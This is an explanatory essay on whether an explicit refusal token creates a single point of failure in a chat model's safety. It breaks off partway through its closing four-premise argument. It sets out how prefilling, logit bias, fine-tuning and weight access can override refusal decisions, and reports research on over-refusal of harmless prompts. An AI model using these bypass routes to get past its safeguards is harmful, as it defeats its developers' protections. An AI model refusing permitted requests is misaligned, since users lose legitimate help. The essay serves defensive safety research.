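# Does putting a language model's safety decision in one explicit token create a single point of failure?

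## How a chat model refuses, and who can interfere with it

A chat model is a large language model that developers have trained further to answer requests in a conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers also train them to refuse some requests, such as one for instructions on breaking into a house. The model generates a refusal piece by piece, as text, just like any other reply. Some researchers want to make the decision explicit by having the model first write one special token that means "refuse" or "respond", and then a reply that follows from it. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained a model this way in *Refusal Tokens*. A decision made in one token may be easier to defeat. Whether it is depends on how a model produces text and which parts of that process an outsider can reach.

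### One token at a time

A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can produce. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that means "end" or the reply reaches a length limit. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls this autoregressive, left-to-right generation.

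Write $x$ for the request and $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the reply. The probability of the whole reply is then a product with one factor per token:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\,P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots P(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ means the reply's tokens before position $t$. Each factor depends on the request and on $y_{<t}$, so an early token can change the probability of every later one.

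The formula doesn't depend on where the earlier tokens came from. If somebody else writes the first five tokens of the reply, the model computes the sixth factor exactly as if it had produced those five itself, and its own probabilities for them no longer matter. Engineers call it prefilling when someone fixes the first tokens of a model's reply and the model continues from there.

### From scores to a choice

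The model does not produce probabilities directly. It first gives each token in the vocabulary a raw score, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is.

Suppose a toy model receives a harmful request and can open its reply with only two tokens, "Sorry", with a logit of 3, and "Yes", with a logit of 1. At temperature 1, the exponentials are $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^1 \approx 2.7$, and dividing each by their sum gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.88 and "Yes" 0.12. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 widens the gap to 0.98 against 0.02, and raising it to 2 narrows the gap to 0.73 against 0.27. A larger vocabulary only adds terms to the sum. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive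 Models with Attention* (2026) gives a three-word example in which logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099.

The software then samples, meaning it picks a token at random according to these probabilities. At temperature 1, the toy model opens with "Sorry" on most tries, but somebody who sends the same request ten times has about a 72% chance of seeing at least one "Yes".

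The odds are also easy to change without altering the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. A logit bias is a number that the software adds to one token's logit before softmax. Adding 4 to the logit for "Yes" raises it from 1 to 5. This swaps the two probabilities, giving "Sorry" 0.12 and "Yes" 0.88.

### Special tokens and the chat template

A chat model receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens. Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library for running open models, explains in its guide *Chat templates* that a chat template builds this sequence by wrapping each message in control tokens. These tokens mark who is speaking and where a message ends. They are special tokens, meaning vocabulary entries that stand for structure instead of ordinary text. Developers choose them freely. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were trained from the same base model but use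 different control tokens, and either would do far worse with the other's.

The marker that matters for refusal is the one that opens the assistant's turn. The template usually puts it at the end of the sequence, and the model's reply starts right after it. Without it, the model may continue writing the user's message. To prefill a reply, the software inserts some words after this marker and the model continues from there. Many recent models write private reasoning before the visible answer. Hugging Face notes that if the prefilled words belong to the visible answer, the template closes the reasoning block before generation starts, so the model cannot use it to reason first.

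A refusal token is a special token that, like any other vocabulary entry, has a logit at every step. In the usual design, it goes in the first position after the marker.

### What safety training changes

A base model, which has only been trained on a large body of text, continues a harmful request about as readily as a harmless one. Developers then train it further, typically with a mixture of supervised fine-tuning and preference training, according to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies, some of which are refusals. Preference training takes several forms, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which scores the model's own replies and makes high-scoring ones more likely, and direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of replies with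 one marked as better. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training both change the model's weights, and therefore its logits.

When asked for instructions on breaking into someone's house, Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open chat model from Meta, gave a 325-token reply that began "I cannot fulfill your request". Other refusals open with "I apologize" or "I am unable". The text of these replies doesn't label them as refusals, so software has to recognise them by their wording. Some interfaces add a label. For example, *Create chat completion*, a reference page for one of OpenAI's developer interfaces, lists a separate field for refusal messages.

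To see where in a reply the training made a difference, researchers compare the safety-trained model with its base model one position at a time. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions, and it grows as their predictions differ more. In the toy case, let $P$ be the safety-trained model, with 0.88 on "Sorry" and 0.12 on "Yes", and let $Q$ be a base model with 0.12 on "Sorry" and 0.88 on "Yes". The divergence is then about 1.5. It would be only about 0.3 if the base model split its probability evenly. Qi and colleagues give both models the same harmful request and the same first $k-1$ tokens of a harmful answer, compute the divergence for token $k$, and repeat this along the answer. They argue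 from the resulting curves that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

### Scoring attacks and refusals

An attack on a chat model, often called a jailbreak, is an attempt to get a harmful answer from a model that would normally refuse. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under attack. Qi and colleagues measure it on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and use GPT-4 to judge whether each reply is harmful. They call the same share without an attack the harmfulness rate, which serves as a baseline.

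The measured refusal rate depends on the requests and on the judge that classifies the replies. Jain and colleagues used the open model Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, checked 150 of its decisions by hand, and agreed with about 91% of them. In 12 of the 13 disagreements, the judge counted a qualified answer as a response when the scoring rules called for a refusal. A gap of a few percentage points between two defences may therefore come from the judge.

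A low attack success rate is also easy to get in a useless way, since a model that refuses everything scores zero. Researchers therefore report over-refusal as well, meaning the refusal of harmless requests. The early Llama 2 chat models had this problem, probably, in the view of Jain and colleagues, because their training data held too many refusals. Their own main test has 1,000 queries that a model should decline and 379 that resemble those but deserve an answer. (The 1,000 include unanswerable and badly posed questions as well as dangerous ones.)

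### Four levels of access

An attack that works for someone with a copy of the model may be impossible for someone typing into a website. Anyone who claims that a safety token fails therefore has to specify who can make it fail. Four kinds of access cover the cases that matter here.

**A person in a chat window** controls only the wording of the request. The operator's software applies the template, sets the temperature and samples the tokens. The person can influence how the reply opens only indirectly, by finding a wording that makes the model produce a different opening.

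**A developer using a programming interface** may have more access, depending on the provider. OpenAI lets developers set a logit bias between −100 and 100 for any token, and says that −100 should ban the token and 100 should force its selection. In the toy example, a bias of 4 was enough to reverse the odds. Some interfaces also report the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position, so a developer can see how close a decision was.

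Providers of closed models have been narrowing these controls. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature and token-probability settings whenever the model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run with reasoning switched off. It is less clear which models accept logit bias. The guide does not list it among the settings to remove, and an OpenAI help page offers it on "supported" models without naming them. In 2025, Microsoft listed it as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models on its Azure cloud service.

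According to its *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic also rejects requests that prefill the reply for Claude Mythos Preview and models from Claude 4.6 on, though earlier models still allow prefilling. It explains that better models rarely need the feature, but mentions that developers had used it to avoid unnecessary refusals. Prefilling is still a standard feature elsewhere. Groq and Huawei Cloud document it for open models they host, and DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* includes a test version that also lets developers supply part of the model's reasoning. Mistral AI's *Prefix Use Cases* lists protection against jailbreaks as a use, since an operator can prefill a safe opening as easily as an attacker can prefill a harmful one.

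**A customer of a fine-tuning service** sends the provider a set of example conversations, and the provider trains a private copy of the model on them. This raises the probability of every token in the example replies, including the opening tokens. The customer therefore changes the model's weights without ever seeing them. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on May 7, 2026, and its remaining active customers will be unable to start training jobs from January 6, 2027. It will keep running the models they have already tuned until it retires the underlying base models. The software company Tessl reports that Google and Amazon still sell managed fine-tuning of Gemini and Claude models to businesses.

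**Someone who holds the weights** runs the model on their own machines, so they can do all of the above without a provider stopping them. They can also rewrite the template, and read or alter the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to the logits. And they can leave out any checks that a provider would run outside the model. OpenAI, for example, runs classifiers for cyber and biological misuse while its GPT-5.6 models are generating, and these can block a reply midway.

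The level depends on how the model is run, not on which model it is. A customer who uses a Llama model on Groq's servers has the second level, and a customer who runs the same model on their own computer has the fourth.

| Who | Opening of the reply | Odds of a chosen token | Weights | Template, activations and outside filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a chat window | Only through the wording of the request | Only through the wording of the request | No | No |
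| Developer with prefilling or logit bias | Yes, with prefilling | Yes, with logit bias | No | No |
| Fine-tuning customer | Through training; directly if the interface allows it | Through training; directly if the interface allows it | Indirectly, through training examples | No |
| Holder of the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

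## What counts as an explicit safety token

An explicit safety token is a token used only to indicate a safety judgement, such as "refuse", "respond" or "harmful". "Sorry" does not qualify, because it can also begin an apology for an arithmetic mistake. Researchers have built several systems that depend on a single token, but in some of them the token does not indicate a safety judgement. Where it does, the systems differ in the token's position, who or what reads it and how much depends on it. These differences determine what an attacker gains by tampering with the token.

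### Refusal tokens

The design of Jain and colleagues is the plainest case. They add a refuse token and a respond token to the vocabulary and put one of them in front of every reply in the training data, depending on whether the reply is a refusal or an answer. Then they run ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to predict the token from the request, and the rest of the reply from the request and the token together:

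$$P(r, y \mid x) = P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)$$

Here $r$ is the refuse-or-respond token and $y$ is the text after it. The first factor classifies requests. The second has learned to generate text that fits the token.

Left alone, the software samples $r$ like any other token. An operator can apply a rule instead. If $C(x)$ is the request wrapped in the chat template, the software emits the refuse token whenever

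$$p(\text{refuse} \mid C(x)) > T$$

and the respond token otherwise. Suppose the model gives the refuse token a probability of 0.3 for a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. With sampling, about three replies in ten would open with the refuse token. With $T = 0.5$ none would, and with $T = 0.1$ all of them would. A lower threshold catches more of the requests that deserve a refusal, and more of those that don't. (If the two tokens share nearly all the probability and the software picks the likelier one, setting $T$ to 0.1 is the same as adding $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ to the refuse token's logit.)

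Jain and colleagues meant their refusal tokens as a control for operators, and they assume that the user is not acting maliciously. In their main experiments, they trained Llama 3 8B, an open base model from Meta, on a mix of UltraChat, a large collection of conversations, and CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a chat model should not simply comply with. CoCoNot contributes about 10,000 refusals in five categories, and only the Safety category is about danger. The other four cover requests that treat the model as a person, for instance by asking for its opinions (Humanizing), lack information or rest on a false premise (Incomplete), have no settled answer (Indeterminate), or need abilities that the model lacks (Unsupported).

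CoCoNot also has about 1,000 contrast examples, which are borderline requests that deserve an answer. The results below show what these examples and the tokens each contribute when the software simply samples. The F1 score combines the share of the model's refusals that were correct with the share of requests needing refusal that it refused, and equals 1 when both are 100%.

| Training data | Tokens | F1 | Safety requests refused | Contrast requests refused |
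|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat only | None | 0.644 | 55.2% | 1.3% |
| With refusals | None | 0.900 | 99.2% | 31.8% |
| With refusals | Refuse, respond | 0.914 | 99.5% | 32.9% |
| With refusals and contrast examples | None | 0.918 | 99.2% | 18.2% |
| With refusals and contrast examples | Refuse, respond | 0.940 | 99.5% | 13.3% |
| With refusals and contrast examples | Five category tokens, respond | 0.935 | 99.2% | 11.6% |

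Most of the gain on harmless requests came from the contrast examples, which cut wrongful refusals from 31.8% to 18.2% without any token. Adding the token lowered them to 13.3%. Without contrast examples, the token slightly increased wrongful refusals. Jain and colleagues suspect that the exact benefit depends on the model and the training settings, though they saw some benefit in every model they tried.

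In the version with category tokens, five refuse tokens replace the single one, and the operator has a choice of rules. Under category thresholding, the software takes the likeliest refuse token and emits it if the operator has selected that category and the probability exceeds $T$. Under sum thresholding, it adds up the probabilities of all the refuse tokens and refuses if

$$\sum_{c} p(\text{refuse}_c \mid C(x)) > T$$

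Summing the refuse tokens' probabilities matters when a request fits several categories. If three refuse tokens have a probability of 0.2 each and the respond token has 0.4, software that picks the most likely token will answer, even though the total probability of refusing is 0.6. On CoCoNot, sum thresholding worked best at $T = 0.6$ and raised F1 from 0.938 to 0.946.

### Single tokens that state no judgement

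Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, also base a defence on the first token of the reply, but they add nothing to the vocabulary. They observe that a safety-trained model opens nearly all its refusals the same way. When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 harmful queries, every refusal began with "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill". They call such openings safety trigger tokens.

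Their defence first collects $N$ refusals from the model and counts how often each token comes first:

$$P_{\text{safety}}(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\big(y_1^{(i)} = y\big)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when refusal $i$ opens with token $y$ and 0 otherwise. The software draws the first token of every reply from this distribution, then lets the model continue normally. The formula does not include the request $x$, so somebody who asks for a cake recipe gets the same forced "I" as somebody who asks for a weapon, and the token cannot carry a judgement about either request. Any judgement happens afterwards, when the model continues from "I" with the request in its context.

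On Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, this cut the success rate from 98% to 0% for an attack that appends an optimised string to the request. For an attack that rewrites the request and hides it inside another task, the rate fell only from 100% to 46%.

In *You Only Need One Single Token to Refine Safety Alignment*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) freeze the model and train a single-token prefix (4,096 numbers in their example) so that the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones more cleanly. They report a better balance between safety and helpfulness across nine models and ten datasets. The prefix influences every decision, but it is the same for every request, so it doesn't show what the model decided.

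The term "safety token" can mislead, because *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses it for tokens whose hidden states (the model's internal activations at a given position) carry strong safety signals. By default, these are the template tokens that open the assistant's turn. Their text is the same whether or not the request is harmful, so a separate detector has to read the signal from the activations.

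### Where the token stands and who reads it

A refusal token comes first in the reply, so the model has to choose whether to refuse before it writes any of the answer. The probability of every later token then depends on that first one. If the operator applies a threshold, the software also uses the refusal token's probability. Other designs change where the token appears, what uses it, or both.

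A guard model is a separate language model that classifies requests or replies for a provider. Llama Guard, a family of open guard models from Meta, opens its output with "safe" or "unsafe" and adds the categories of harm if the verdict is "unsafe". "Safe" is an ordinary English word, but in this position it only states the verdict, so it counts as an explicit safety token. The provider's software can compare the token's probability with a threshold, much as it can with a refusal token. The verdict goes only to the software, not to the chat model, and fixing the first words of the chat model's reply does not directly change the first token of the guard's output.

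STShield (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains the chat model to append a one-token safety indicator to its own response. This token can reflect the whole response, which a refusal token at the start of the reply cannot do, but by then the model has already written the text. Another design, the red flag token, can appear at any point where the model's own text turns harmful.

The most elaborate arrangement comes from Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*. They argue that current training assumes a model will pick up the task of telling harmful requests from harmless ones implicitly, while it learns everything else. The safety signal then competes with lessons about tone, style and phrasing, and gets diluted. Their remedy is a classification token at the start of the input. A small added component, the classification head, turns the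 model's activations at this token into a label, benign or malicious. Training adds the error on this label to the usual error on the text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$$

They keep the weight $\lambda$ at 0.1 or 0.01 so that classification does not crowd out the model's other abilities.

The model can draw on this token's activations while writing the reply, and the software reads the token's label. If the label is "malicious" at the start, the software inserts the opening of a refusal and the model goes on to explain why it refuses. The software also has the model recompute the label while it writes, and intervenes if the label becomes "malicious" and stays that way for a few steps. The classification token never appears in the reply, so a user who can only edit the reply cannot overwrite it.

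Li and Kim report attack success rates below 1% against several jailbreaks, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data left rates as high as 93%. It is hard to credit this difference to explicitness alone, because the full system has a dedicated label, repeated checks and inserted refusal text, and the fine-tuned baseline has none of these. Performance clearly dropped when Li and Kim removed the inserted text or the special rules for which words affect the classification token. The experiments therefore support the effectiveness of the full system more strongly than the claim that an explicit signal makes alignment less superficial.

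### Gate or report

A gate is a token that determines whether text is produced or released. A report only describes a decision made elsewhere. The difference shows when somebody changes the token and leaves everything else alone. For a refusal token, the size of the effect on request $x$ is

$$\Delta(x) = P(\text{refusal} \mid x,\ r = \text{refuse}) - P(\text{refusal} \mid x,\ r = \text{respond})$$

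where the software sets $r$ by hand. A perfect gate has $\Delta = 1$, because the token settles the matter. A pure report has $\Delta = 0$, because the model refuses or answers regardless.

How often token and text agree is not enough to show whether a token counts as an explicit safety token. In the main test of Jain and colleagues, the model opened 1,048 replies with the refuse token, and the judge classed 1,019 of them as refusals. It opened 323 with the respond token, and 277 of those were answers. Token and text agreed in about 95% of cases, so, as Jain and colleagues point out, the token doesn't guarantee the behaviour. Many of the mismatched replies after a refuse token gave a disclaimer and then an answer. When asked for its personal opinion on climate change, for example, the model wrote that it had none and then summarised the science.

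But a pure report could also agree with the text 95% of the time, because the token and the text both depend on the same request. Only an intervention can separate the two, and Jain and colleagues ran one on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that models tend to refuse and 200 unsafe ones. They switched the refuse token off, so that every reply opened with the respond token:

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
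|---|---|---|
| Single refuse token, normal use | 90.5% | 16.4% |
| Single refuse token, switched off | 63.5% | 5.6% |
| Category tokens, normal use | 88.5% | 12.0% |
| Category tokens, switched off | 72.5% | 6.8% |

When forced to start with the respond token, the single-token model still refused 127 of the 200 unsafe prompts, so the average $\Delta$ across all 200 is at most 0.365. On the safe prompts, switching off the refusal token removed about two thirds of the wrongful refusals. The token therefore only partly controls refusal, and it matters most where the model was uncertain. Its control is partial probably because the model had also learned to refuse from data outside CoCoNot. After training on UltraChat alone, it already refused 55% of CoCoNot's Safety requests.

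Software can turn a report into a gate. A guard model's verdict is only a report if it goes to a log file, but it becomes a complete gate if a program always blocks the replies it flags. The indicator in STShield can be either. If the provider holds the reply back until the indicator arrives, the indicator is a gate on release. If the provider shows the reply word by word, it is only a report, because the reader has already seen the whole reply. Li and Kim considered making their label a complete gate, with a fixed refusal as soon as it changed to malicious, but decided against it because a single wrong label would then mean refusing a harmless request without explanation.

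### Hard cases

The words "I cannot" at the start of a reply don't meet the definition of an explicit safety token, because they are ordinary words with other uses ("I cannot recommend this book highly enough"). They can still have much the same effect as a refusal token, since the model continues from them and usually goes on to refuse. Gu and colleagues conclude that advanced models compress complex safety decisions into one initial token. They studied refusals from eight models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. At least 86% of each model's refusals began with "I", and in six of the models all of them did.

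Their own usability tests suggest that "I" does not contain the decision. If it did, forcing it on every request would make a model refuse everything. On XSTest's safe prompts, forcing "I" raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal rate only from 41.2% to 42.4%. The largest increase among the four models they tested was in Google's open model Gemma-2-9B-IT, from 12.0% to 20.8%. That increase is larger than their description of the rates as nearly comparable suggests, but the model still answered about four in five safe prompts. Starting with "I" makes a refusal more likely, but the outcome still depends on whether the model continues with "cannot" or "can help".

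A verdict inside a reasoning trace, the private text that some models write before the answer, is harder to classify. Developers have trained some of these models to reason about safety there. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) lists several such methods, including Deliberative Alignment, in which the model reasons over written safety specifications. A model may write in its trace that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. That sentence is a judgement about the particular request, and it is in the model's context when the model writes the answer. But it has no fixed wording or position, so software would have to interpret it like any other text. It is therefore not an explicit safety token, though a special verdict token at the end of the reasoning would be.

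Whether such a sentence is a gate has to be tested in each model by replacing it with its opposite and seeing whether the answer changes. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on the written text alone, because it describes reasoning models whose final output looks safe while their internal state does not. An outside evaluator gives the output a safety score $p_y$, and a classifier computes a second score $p_z$ from the model's hidden state. The paper calls alignment superficial when $p_y \approx 1$ and the two scores differ by at least some constant $\delta$. The classifier can be wrong, so a gap between the scores suggests but does not prove that the output differs from the model's internal decision.

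The table sorts the designs and the hard cases.

| Token | States a judgement on this request | Where it stands | Who reads it | Gate or report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal token (Jain and colleagues) | Yes | First in the reply | The model, and software that applies a threshold | Partial gate |
| Guard model's verdict | Yes | First in the guard's output | The provider's software | Gate if the software enforces it |
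| STShield's indicator (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | After the reply | The provider's software | Gate only if the software holds the reply back |
| Classification token (Li and Kim) | Yes | Start of the input, with repeated checks | The model and the software | Gate, though the model still writes the refusal |
| Safety trigger token (Gu and colleagues) | No | First in the reply | The model | Neither, as the rule ignores the request |
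| Learned prefix (Yu and colleagues) | No | Before the text it influences | The model | Neither, as it never varies |
| Plain "I cannot" | Yes, in ordinary words | Usually first in the reply | The model, and software that matches phrases | Partial gate |
| Verdict in a reasoning trace | Yes, in ordinary words | Before the visible answer | The model | Unknown without an intervention |

### The case for a separate token

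A model can refuse in ordinary words, but one reason to add an explicit token is that the operator can then adjust the refusal rate without retraining. A medical service and a homework helper could run the same weights with different thresholds. Finding a good threshold also takes little compute. Jain and colleagues ran the model once per request, read off the token and compared it with the correct label, without generating any replies. They tried a range of thresholds because they did not assume that a probability of 0.3 means a 30% chance that refusing is right. The best value depended on the data and the rule. It was 0.1 for questions about events after the model's training data ended and 0.6 for sum thresholding on CoCoNot.

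Ordinary tokens can also provide this kind of control. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) adjusts the ones with which a model opens its refusals. The method compares the model's predictions with and without an extreme safety instruction to find which tokens the instruction makes more likely, then raises or lowers their probability for each request. Across five benchmarks, it reduced refusals of harmless queries by 10.35% on average and slightly increased refusals of malicious ones. An explicit token makes the adjustment simpler because there is only one known token to adjust and no need for a second set of predictions.

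Auditing is a stronger argument for an explicit token. Jain and colleagues tried to count refusals on XSTest with a list of typical phrases, but the list missed some of the ways their models refused, so they had GPT-4 judge the replies instead. With a refusal token, software can count refusals by counting tokens, and it can log the token's probability to find close calls. The model with the token was also somewhat more consistent. Over five attempts at each query, it refused every time or answered every time for 87% of queries, compared with 81% for a model without the token.

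The accuracy of the count depends on how often the replies match their tokens. In the main test, about 5% of the single-token model's replies and about 8% of the category-token model's didn't match. Most of these were refusals after a respond token, which an auditor who looked only at the tokens would miss.

Category tokens make it possible to change one kind of refusal without changing the others. Jain and colleagues suppressed one category's token at a time and measured refusal rates across all five categories. Each suppression lowered refusals in its own category and had little effect on the rest, except for Humanizing requests. Many of these are requests for stock tips or financial advice, which a model can also decline because it lacks current data, has no access to the user's portfolio or should not give risky advice. With the Humanizing token suppressed, the model could still emit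 another category's token and refuse for one of those reasons.

The control also works in the other direction. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 for two categories of request raised the refusal rate from 85.2% to 90.1% for Humanizing requests and from 85.6% to 93.6% for Indeterminate requests. Wrongful refusals of contrast requests rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. Applying the same threshold to the single refuse token raised wrongful refusals from 13.3% with ordinary sampling to 22.8%.

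It is less clear that the model represents these categories separately. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for a refusal direction, a direction in the model's activations that controls whether it refuses, for each of 11 categories of refusal. The directions differed, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet pushing the activations along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The categories seemed to share a common core, and the differences mostly affected the style of the refusal.

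Training with category tokens may change this. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) cites work that fine-tuned a model with such tokens, found separable directions for the categories and used them to control several kinds of refusal. An operator who wants to relax refusals about stock tips but keep those about weapons would still have to test both, because a request that no longer triggers one category's token can trigger another's.

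## What security engineers mean by a single point of failure

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone makes the whole system fail. Whether a safety token is one depends on what counts as system failure. SNIA's *Single Point Of Failure*, a dictionary entry from a data-storage industry association, defines the term as a component or path whose failure would make the system inoperable. That definition suits a disk array, where the worry is losing access to data, but not a chat model, which is still operating when it explains how to break into a house. NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a guide from the US standards agency, fits better. It states that the failure of one element should not lead to unacceptable loss, and that such a loss should require several independent malfunctions. For a chat model, the unacceptable loss is a harmful answer that reaches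 the user.

The answer also depends on what counts as part of the system. A provider's system includes the template, the sampling software and any outside filters, while someone who runs downloaded weights at home may have only the model. The same token can therefore be a single point of failure in one deployment and not in the other.

### Why engineers often want one small decision point

Security engineers often recommend concentrating a system's decisions in a few components rather than spreading them over many. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) advised the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The threat was a malicious user with a legitimate account who writes a program to get at other people's data. Operating systems of the time had security checks scattered through them, and nobody could tell whether every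 place that needed a check had one.

Anderson recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user and a column for each file. If Alice's row contains only "read" under the payroll file, the monitor lets her program read the file and stops it from writing to it. Anderson set three requirements:

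- **Tamper-proof.** If a user can alter the monitor, its checks are worthless.
- **Always invoked.** Any program that may skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism, and has to meet the other two requirements itself.
- **Small enough to analyse and test completely.** Otherwise nobody can know that the check works in every case.

Two of these requirements reappear in a 1975 list of eight design principles, which *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* revisits. One is complete mediation, which means checking every access to every object. The other is economy of mechanism, which means keeping the design simple so that it is easier to test. NIST still uses Anderson's requirements and adds that nobody should be able to bypass the mechanism. It also extends "tamper-proof" to the data the mechanism relies on.

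Anderson's example of a failure is GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But the program had to call the operating system to read or write files, and the operating system mostly ran with this memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. GCOS III did not itself qualify as a reference monitor, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely. Several teams of testers had also broken into it.

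Anderson considered such break-ins a poor substitute for analysis. Attempts to break in can find flaws, but they cannot show that a system is secure. The same limit applies to attack success rates. A score of 0% against six known jailbreaks is weak evidence that a seventh would fail, whereas a complete analysis of a small mechanism would cover attacks that nobody has tried yet.

One decision point is therefore not necessarily a single point of failure, because it may deny access when it breaks, or another safeguard may back it up. Without either, Anderson's design depends entirely on the monitor being as hard to corrupt as he required. NIST wants designers to use as few trusted elements as practicable and also to avoid single points of failure, and it acknowledges that its principles can conflict.

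A refusal token only appears to meet Anderson's size requirement. The token is one vocabulary entry, and a program that reads it can be a few lines long. But NIST distinguishes deciding whether to restrict something from enforcing that decision, and here the model makes the decision. Llama 3 8B, which Jain and colleagues trained to use refusal tokens, has about 8 billion weights. The comparison with GCOS III is loose because weights are not instructions, but nobody can inspect 8 billion weights and establish that the model will always produce the right token.

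Whether the token meets the other two requirements depends on what access someone has to the model. A developer who can prefill the response may put something else in the token's position, so the check is not always invoked. Anyone who can set logit biases or has a copy of the weights can tamper with the check.

### What happens when a check breaks

The 1975 list also includes fail-safe defaults, which means the system denies access unless a rule grants it. *A Contemporary Look* illustrates the idea with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency.

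Mistakes are easier to notice, as well as less dangerous, in a system that denies access by default. A user mistakenly left off a list of permitted users can't get in and will probably complain, whereas someone mistakenly left off a list of banned users gets in, and nobody may notice.

Engineers call a system fail-open if it allows requests when a safeguard breaks, and fail-closed if it denies them. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* uses the official term "fail secure" for devices at a network's boundary, such as firewalls. When one of these devices stops working, the system must not enter a state in which its intended security properties no longer hold. The failure must not let outside information into the device or allow an unauthorised release. For a chat model, the release is what matters, because the harm is in the model's output.

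(The terms also have a looser use. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, call current refusal training fail-open because suppressing one feature of a model's internal activations is often enough to stop it refusing.)

Denying is not always the safer choice. A door that unlocks in a power cut leaves the stockroom unsecured but lets people escape a fire. The door's designer has to decide which loss is worse, and a chat service's designer has to make the same kind of decision about replies that have no safety token.

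### Control signals on the user's channel

In-band signalling means sending control signals over the same channel as users' data. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, explains the danger with the American telephone network of the 1960s. The switches that connected calls took commands as tones on the same lines that carried voices. A 2,600-hertz tone signalled that a long-distance line was idle, and a caller who played it into a pay phone could make calls without paying. A plastic whistle from a box of breakfast cereal produced the right pitch. Other callers imitated the tones that signalled coins dropping into the phone.

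AT&T, which ran the network, could change the tones, make them more complicated or try to keep them secret, but a caller could still send any sound that the equipment could. Signaling System 7, which became standard in the 1980s, fixed this by carrying the commands on a separate channel, so a caller's whistle could no longer control the network.

Schneier sees the same weakness in language models, which take instructions and data in one stream of text. A provider can block an individual attack once it is published, but not the whole class. He also doubts that the telephone remedy can be applied to language models, because their usefulness depends on letting the text they receive change what they do.

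A safety token in the reply is also an in-band signal. It sits in the same sequence as the user's request and the model's answer, and the model cannot check whether a respond token came from its own assessment of the request.

Special tokens have one protection that the telephone tones lacked. Each has a reserved number in the vocabulary, and the tokenizer, the software that converts text into tokens, can be written so that nothing a user types produces that number. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relays AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's warning that some tokenizers turn typed markers into real control tokens. Karpathy compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the database runs them. A copy of OpenAI's tokenizer code hosted by GeneNetwork raises an error by default when the text contains a special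 token.

Such a filter keeps a user from typing the token, but the user can still influence whether the model produces it. The telephone company could move its commands to a separate line because its own equipment generated them. A refusal token, however, comes from a model that has just read the attacker's request, which may be worded to make the respond token more likely. Clearly labeling who wrote each part of the text offers limited help. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that when the tags marking a speaker conflict with the style of the text, the style dominates in the model's internal representation of the speaker.

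A guard model comes closer to the telephone remedy because its verdict isn't part of the chat model's reply. But the guard still reads text that the attacker wrote or influenced, so someone has to secure the guard too, as Schneier points out about models that screen for attacks.

### The argument in four premises

The case against putting a safety decision in one token can now be set out in full:

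1. One token carries the decision to refuse or answer.
2. An attacker can set that token, suppress it or retrain the model that produces it.
3. The rest of the system follows the token, and nothing else intervenes.
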